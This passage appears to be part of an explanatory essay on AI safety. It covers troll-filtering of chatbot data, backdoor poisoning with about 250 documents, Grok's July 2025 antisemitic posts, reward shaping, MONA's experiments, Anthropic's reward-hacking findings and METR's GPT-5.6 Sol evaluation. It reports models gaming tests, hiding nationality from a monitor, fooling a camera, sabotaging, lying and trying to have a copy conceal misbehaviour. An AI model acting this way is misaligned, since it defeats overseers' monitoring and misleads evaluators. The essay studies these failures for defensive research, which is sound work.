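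Removing users entirely discards the correct labels that part-time trolls provide. The combined method can remove the worst users and then check the remaining examples individually, and it did best or joint best against every kind of troll except gaslight trolls. When all the users were helpers, however, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it misclassified some of their correct labels as trolling.

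None of the methods handled gaslight trolls better than ordinary training did. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data had no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' messages. The model that checks the labels learns from the same data, so if every veiled insult there is marked safe, it will probably accept those labels.

Conversations with a public chatbot resemble this difficult case because people do not label their own messages as unsafe, so a program that only imitates them treats everything they write as acceptable. Ju and colleagues also examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages.

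For this test, the researchers used a safety classifier already trained on other data. Combining a message's score with the average score of the same person's other messages identified bad messages better than the message's score alone. The classifier supplied an outside standard of what was inappropriate, which Yampolskiy had said such systems need. But the test covered only 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the remaining messages after removing the bad ones.

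These methods work because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. The methods would be much less useful against thousands of accounts that send one message each, because the program would have no other messages from the same user to check. Ju and colleagues also did not study what happens when a system keeps learning from new conversations, so they do not know whether it would accumulate mistakes or correct them. They expected the types of troll to vary between deployments, and cited Tay and XiaoIce as an example.

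### How few documents can poison a language model

Current language models learn largely from enormous collections of public text, so an attacker may be able to influence a model by publishing text that its developers later collect, without talking to the model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how much text this would take.

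Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, intended to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

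At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. These results suggest that the number of documents matters much more than the percentage.

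The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from a smaller set of selected examples. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when they increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

A plausible reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model almost nothing about what should follow the trigger. If this is right, the figure of 250 poisoned documents probably does not apply to making a model racist in everyday conversation, where those documents would have to compete with a vast amount of ordinary text.

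Souly and colleagues also tested only narrow backdoors, and did not check whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally add before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that attackers mainly struggle to get their text into the training data at all, and that defenders can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

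Tay's attackers could see the chatbot's reply at once and try something else if an attempt failed, whereas someone who plants documents for a future model has to wait until its developers have trained it, without knowing whether they used the documents.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, formerly Twitter, and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and mistakenly added outdated instructions to Grok's existing ones. The update was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online.

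To find the cause, xAI experimented with the wording of the instructions, including by removing parts of them. It identified lines that told Grok to reflect the tone and context of a post, to be unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have responded responsibly or refused.

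If xAI is right, the update and the users changed only the context, *c*. The instructions told the model to follow the thread, which users wrote. The model did not need to learn from them, so its weights, θ, could have stayed the same. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The company's remedy also fits this account. It removed the outdated code and restructured the system around the model, whereas correcting a model trained on poisoned data would usually require further training.

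The episode is also relevant to the claim that Tay maximised engagement. xAI wrote that Grok sometimes ignored its core values to make a response engaging. An instruction to be engaging may therefore have contributed to offensive replies, even though no program was counting responses or adjusting itself to get more of them.

xAI had an obvious interest in blaming an update instead of its model, and its explanation may be incomplete. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which is hard to explain if Grok was only following the posts in a thread. The instruction about not being afraid to offend could have contributed to those.

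In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) pointed to another instruction, published by xAI over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Writing before xAI gave its explanation, she concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed as well. This seems right, because instructions can only bring out what a model is already able to write. But it doesn't imply that Grok had learned from the users it was talking to that day.

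A few days later, xAI reported a related problem with a newer model, Grok 4, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025)). The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The offensive answer again came from the context, in this case search results. Those pages could also end up in the training data of a later model, which might then repeat the name without searching.

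## Designing rewards and training against bad surprises

AlphaGo Zero could learn from a single reward at the end of each game because it played millions of games. Robots cannot practise as easily, so their designers often use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for steps towards the goal.

### Rewarding steps towards the goal

A system may learn to collect the smaller rewards and never reach the goal, like the circling boat in CoastRunners. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is a rough guess at how close the situation is to the goal. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

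*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 1, they count in full and *F* is the change in potential, so an agent that goes forward and then back loses exactly as much reward as it gained.

Suppose a boat race has three buoys, A, B and C, with potentials of 1, 2 and 3. The start has a potential of 0, and crossing the finish line after C earns the main reward of 10. The table compares potential-based shaping with a plain bonus of 1 for each buoy the boat reaches.

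| Step | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| C back to A | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Whole loop | 3 | 0 |

With a plain bonus of 1 point per buoy, a boat that races past the buoys to the finish earns 13 points, but a boat that circles five times reaches 15 buoys and earns 15. With potential-based shaping, circling earns nothing extra, however many loops the boat makes. The sum adds and subtracts each potential between the first and last once, so only those two remain.

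Without a correction at the end of the race, the circling boat would keep the 3 points it had gained on the way to C if time ran out there. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. The last step then subtracts those 3 points, whether the boat crosses the finish line or runs out of time. The racing boat ends with 10 points and the circling boat with 0.

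The result also holds when γ is below 1. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the value after shaping as

*Q*′(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a situation by the same amount, the situation's potential, so the best policy stays the same. If two actions were worth 10 and 6 and the potential is 3, they are now worth 7 and 3, and the first is still better by 4.

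Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that no other form of shaping reward guarantees this. *Robusta* (2021) restates their theorem as saying that, for any other form, there is some environment and some main reward for which no policy that is best with shaping is also best without it. Other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments. The plain bonus for buoys would be safe on a course where the boat could not turn back, but the designer would have to be sure of that.

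Potential-based shaping has drawbacks too. The designer has to choose the potentials, and a poor choice can slow learning. The guarantee also applies to the best policy, which training may not reach. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classic guarantee assumes fixed potentials, while many modern systems revise their guidance as they learn. It is still unclear how fast the guidance can change without disrupting learning.

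Potential-based shaping preserves any fault in the main reward. OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward in CoastRunners, so adding shaping would have left circling as rewarding as before. The technique helps when a designer can already score the outcome correctly but the system takes too long to find it.

### Learning the reward from human judgement

For many tasks, nobody can write a correct formula for the outcome. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge whether a system has achieved an outcome than to specify it exactly. A person watching the robot arm flip the Lego brick would have seen at once that the arm hadn't stacked it.

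A common method asks people to compare pairs of attempts, then trains a reward model to predict their choices. If *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*) are the scores this network gives two attempts, the predicted chance that a person prefers *A* is

P(*A* preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))).

If people prefer *A* 73% of the time, the network fits their choices best when it scores *A* about 1 point higher than the alternative. The system then trains to earn high scores from the network, which can rate far more attempts than people could watch.

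An early failure of this method comes from work by Christiano and others in 2017. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it into thinking it had succeeded.

The reward model may have predicted that person's judgement perfectly, but a real grasp and a fake one looked alike on camera. Thousands more comparisons from the same angle would have repeated the mistake, though a second camera might have fixed it. Krakovna and colleagues say that further feedback can correct a system that exploits an inaccurate reward model, but this works only if the people giving the feedback can see what went wrong. The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery had a related weakness, because users could sincerely like an answer that was bad for them.

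A reward model can also misjudge attempts unlike those it learned from, and training tends to find the attempts that the reward model overrates. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that measured this. As a system was trained harder to maximise a learned reward, its performance on a more trustworthy reward rose to a peak and then fell. Developers could stop training at the peak, but they need a second measure that training has not optimised to find it.

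Developers often limit the damage from specification gaming by penalising a system for moving too far from its initial behaviour. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that this distance doesn't measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. In Go, such a penalty would have discouraged Move 37 about as strongly as a blunder that human players were equally unlikely to make.

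### Limiting what a system learns after release

A developer can stop a system from learning once it is public. Hostile users may still provoke bad replies in their own conversations, but they can't change what the system writes to other users. However, the system also can't improve or correct its mistakes until the next version. As a compromise, the developer can store conversations, filter out hostile data, and retrain later, which gives staff time to inspect what the system will learn.

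Tay is weaker evidence for restricting how chatbots learn from users than people usually assume, because nobody outside Microsoft has shown that such learning caused its worst posts. An anonymous developer's chatbot that turned racist after talking to one vitriolic person is a better example, although only an anecdote. Such restrictions are also not enough if xAI is right that Grok's antisemitic posts required no change to the model's weights.

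Limiting what a system can do may help where limiting what it learns does not. Farquhar and colleagues mention a program that manages a data centre's workload and can act freely, but only within a safe range. Similarly, a developer could prevent an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files. The researchers caution that this approach suits settings where people know which actions are risky and where there are few ways to reach any given outcome. It suits conversation poorly, because there are endless ways to write something offensive. But Tay repeated dictated text through a single function, which Microsoft could have removed without limiting the rest of the conversation.

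#### Testing with hostile users first

Microsoft's stress tests missed a flaw that Twitter users found within a day, which can easily happen when a system has far more users than test conversations. Suppose that one hostile conversation in 1,000 would expose a certain flaw. A team that holds 100 such conversations has about a 10% chance of finding it, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If 10,000 hostile users then try once each, at least one will almost certainly find it.

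Skilled testers should be better than chance at finding failures, and automated attackers can be better still. The adversaries that beat KataGo are good evidence for testing a system against an opponent trying to make it fail, even if the system already beats everyone who plays it normally. But this testing can be expensive, and fixing the flaws it finds may not stop new versions of the same attack.

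Farquhar and colleagues use the term "patching" for fixing a flaw after release. They say it depends on somebody noticing the bad behaviour, and on the developers finding a fix that does not break the system and being able to replace the running system before it does serious harm. Microsoft noticed the problem with Tay and could switch the chatbot off, but by then people had taken screenshots of the tweets. Patching also fails entirely if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad, which is the problem MONA addresses.

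### Allowing only plans that an overseer can judge

Researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes a later reward easier to get. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with the reward it earns at once plus the rewards that follow later. A first step that sets up an exploit therefore becomes more likely once the exploit pays off. MONA credits the action *a* in situation *s* only with

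*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be later, and the overseer has to make it without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives a reward of 0.8 for any correct set of tests. If the tests are thorough, the program passes 60% of them and earns 0.6, while if they are easy, it passes them all and earns 1. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.8 and the thorough ones with 1.4, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.8, so training doesn't favour either.

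The overseer in this example never noticed that the tests were easy. Approval-based training usually requires somebody to recognise bad behaviour, but MONA can remove the incentive for it even when nobody does.

#### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, they gave both methods the same feedback.

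| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | High measured reward, poor code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Deciding on loans | Used nationality, which it was supposed to ignore | Got about the best score possible without it |
| Pushing a box into a hole | Interfered with a camera to earn extra reward | Did the task as intended |

The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. The researchers had to instruct it to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much. They judged the results with tests the model had not written. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests and code that did little more than pass them. The model trained with MONA also wrote such tests during training but did not keep doing so.

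In the loan experiment, the same kind of model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A second model penalised any summary that referred to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

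0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Ordinary training pushed the average above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model had evidently learned to pass on nationality in a form the monitor did not catch. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, and the model's score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

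The monitor's penalty does not fully explain why the ordinary model hid nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The box-pushing task took place on a small grid and allowed many more steps. Heath reports the rates for a neural network in this setting from data the original team had released. With ordinary training, the final rate of reward hacking was 91.5% and the rate of intended behaviour 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started one network from a policy that always exploited the camera, and training with MONA removed that behaviour, which shows that MONA can correct an exploit a system has already learned as well as prevent it from discovering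 one.

These results are strong, but they come from settings that the researchers built to make multi-step hacking possible and easy to see. The researchers also tried to study collusion between agents in auctions, but reported that ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

#### Where the approval comes from

The overseer must not base approval on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when it does. In the loan setting, they had a fixed copy of a model make the decision from each summary, then used its score as the approval. The hidden use of nationality came back because the summaries that revealed nationality again earned the most approval.

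In the box-pushing task, the researchers could calculate good approval from a policy that already did the task properly, which real overseers don't have. Heath replaced the calculated approval with networks that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. His best run showed no hacking, but the system did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, which he calls under-optimisation. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so more training might have improved the result or brought the hacking back.

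A reader of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about MONA raised a related worry, that a system might learn actions that look good to its judges but achieve nothing. Shah replied that an overseer who approves a wrong click on a website can approve going back at the next step, so he expected the system to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. His reply is reasonable for tasks where mistakes soon become visible, but less reassuring for tasks where they don't, as with the robot hand.

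MONA does not prevent hacking within a single step, such as flattery, where one answer can earn approval at once. It also does not guarantee that a system will avoid longer exploits, since the first step of one might happen to look good for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that actively searches for exploits.

#### Whether MONA would have found Move 37

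Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. The blog post acknowledges that MONA gives up incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good.

An invented example shows why training can't easily keep the good surprises and reject the bad ones. The numbers are scores out of 100.

| Plan | Overseer's estimate | Measured result | Real value |
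|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Brilliant unfamiliar plan | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar exploit | 40 | 60 | 10 |

The brilliant plan and the exploit cannot be told apart during training because their real value is unknown. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose either one over the familiar plan, while MONA trains it to avoid both. Accepting an unfamiliar plan gains 5 points if it is brilliant and loses 45 if it is an exploit, so accepting such plans is worthwhile on average only if more than 90% of them are brilliant.

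In Go, winning is both the measured result and the real aim, so MONA would have kept AlphaGo Zero from learning some of its best moves while giving almost no protection against specification gaming. The restriction makes much more sense for a system whose measured results nobody trusts. Farquhar and colleagues similarly write that MONA is most valuable where evaluations of outcomes are imperfect.

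MONA allows a system to do more than copy people. If the approval is an expert's estimate of the position after each move, the system can use that estimate to compare every available move, including the best one, which the expert sometimes overlooks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, the resulting policy earns at least as much measured reward as the expert's own. The system could also propose a new strategy and explain why it should work. Such an explanation might have persuaded an expert to approve a few of AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, though probably not Move 37, which puzzled even Baker.

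Overseers could also take longer over their judgement or get help. A panel of Go players with weeks to analyse the position might have approved Move 37 in advance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest research teams and prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. But the overseer then has to trust the helpers. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary might correctly predict that the summary would earn a high reward, and the overseer would approve the exploit without understanding why the reward was high. In Go, the obvious helper would be another Go program, but such programs can be confident and wrong, as KataGo has been.

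When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems of that time. They thought that the possible harm was still limited and that developers could usually detect and patch reward hacking, so they advised monitoring systems more closely first.

### Reward hacking in language models since 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model had learned to exploit its rewards in the company's real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that the researchers first gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate the rewards, then trained it in those environments. The resulting problems went beyond programming tasks and included deception and sabotage.

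Strictly instructing the model not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely, plausibly because the training still rewarded hacking. A model that hacks despite the instruction is rewarded for breaking a rule, and may learn to break other rules too. If this is right, developers could reduce this wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The model would still exploit the reward, so they would have to fix that separately.

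Another experiment suggests that models that learn to exploit rewards do not always become deceptive or hostile more generally. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to exploit rewards through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar environments, but showed no such wider change. The hints in Anthropic's experiment could explain why the results differed, but so could other differences between the models and their training. Both experiments support the narrower claim that language models can learn to exploit flawed rewards for programming tasks.

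#### When the test itself is the proxy

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the set has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time.

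METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
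| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest because the estimates treat cheating differently. In a hypothetical set of ten attempts at a long task, four succeed honestly, three fail and three involve cheating. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers discard those runs, and 70% if it counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon at the first rate and within it at the other two. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

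METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer without doing the work. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

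METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because testers who could catch this would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

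Farquhar and colleagues compare training a system against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The loan experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a system that hides what a monitor looks for, although the reversed penalty suggests that the monitor was not the main cause in that case. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A developer who leaves that reasoning out of the reward loses one way to correct it, but gives the model less incentive to conceal its intentions.

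Outside testers cannot easily tell whether a model that shows no bad behaviour is safe or has learned to hide it. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish this, because it requires deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards, access to the chain of thought, and information about internal incidents. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
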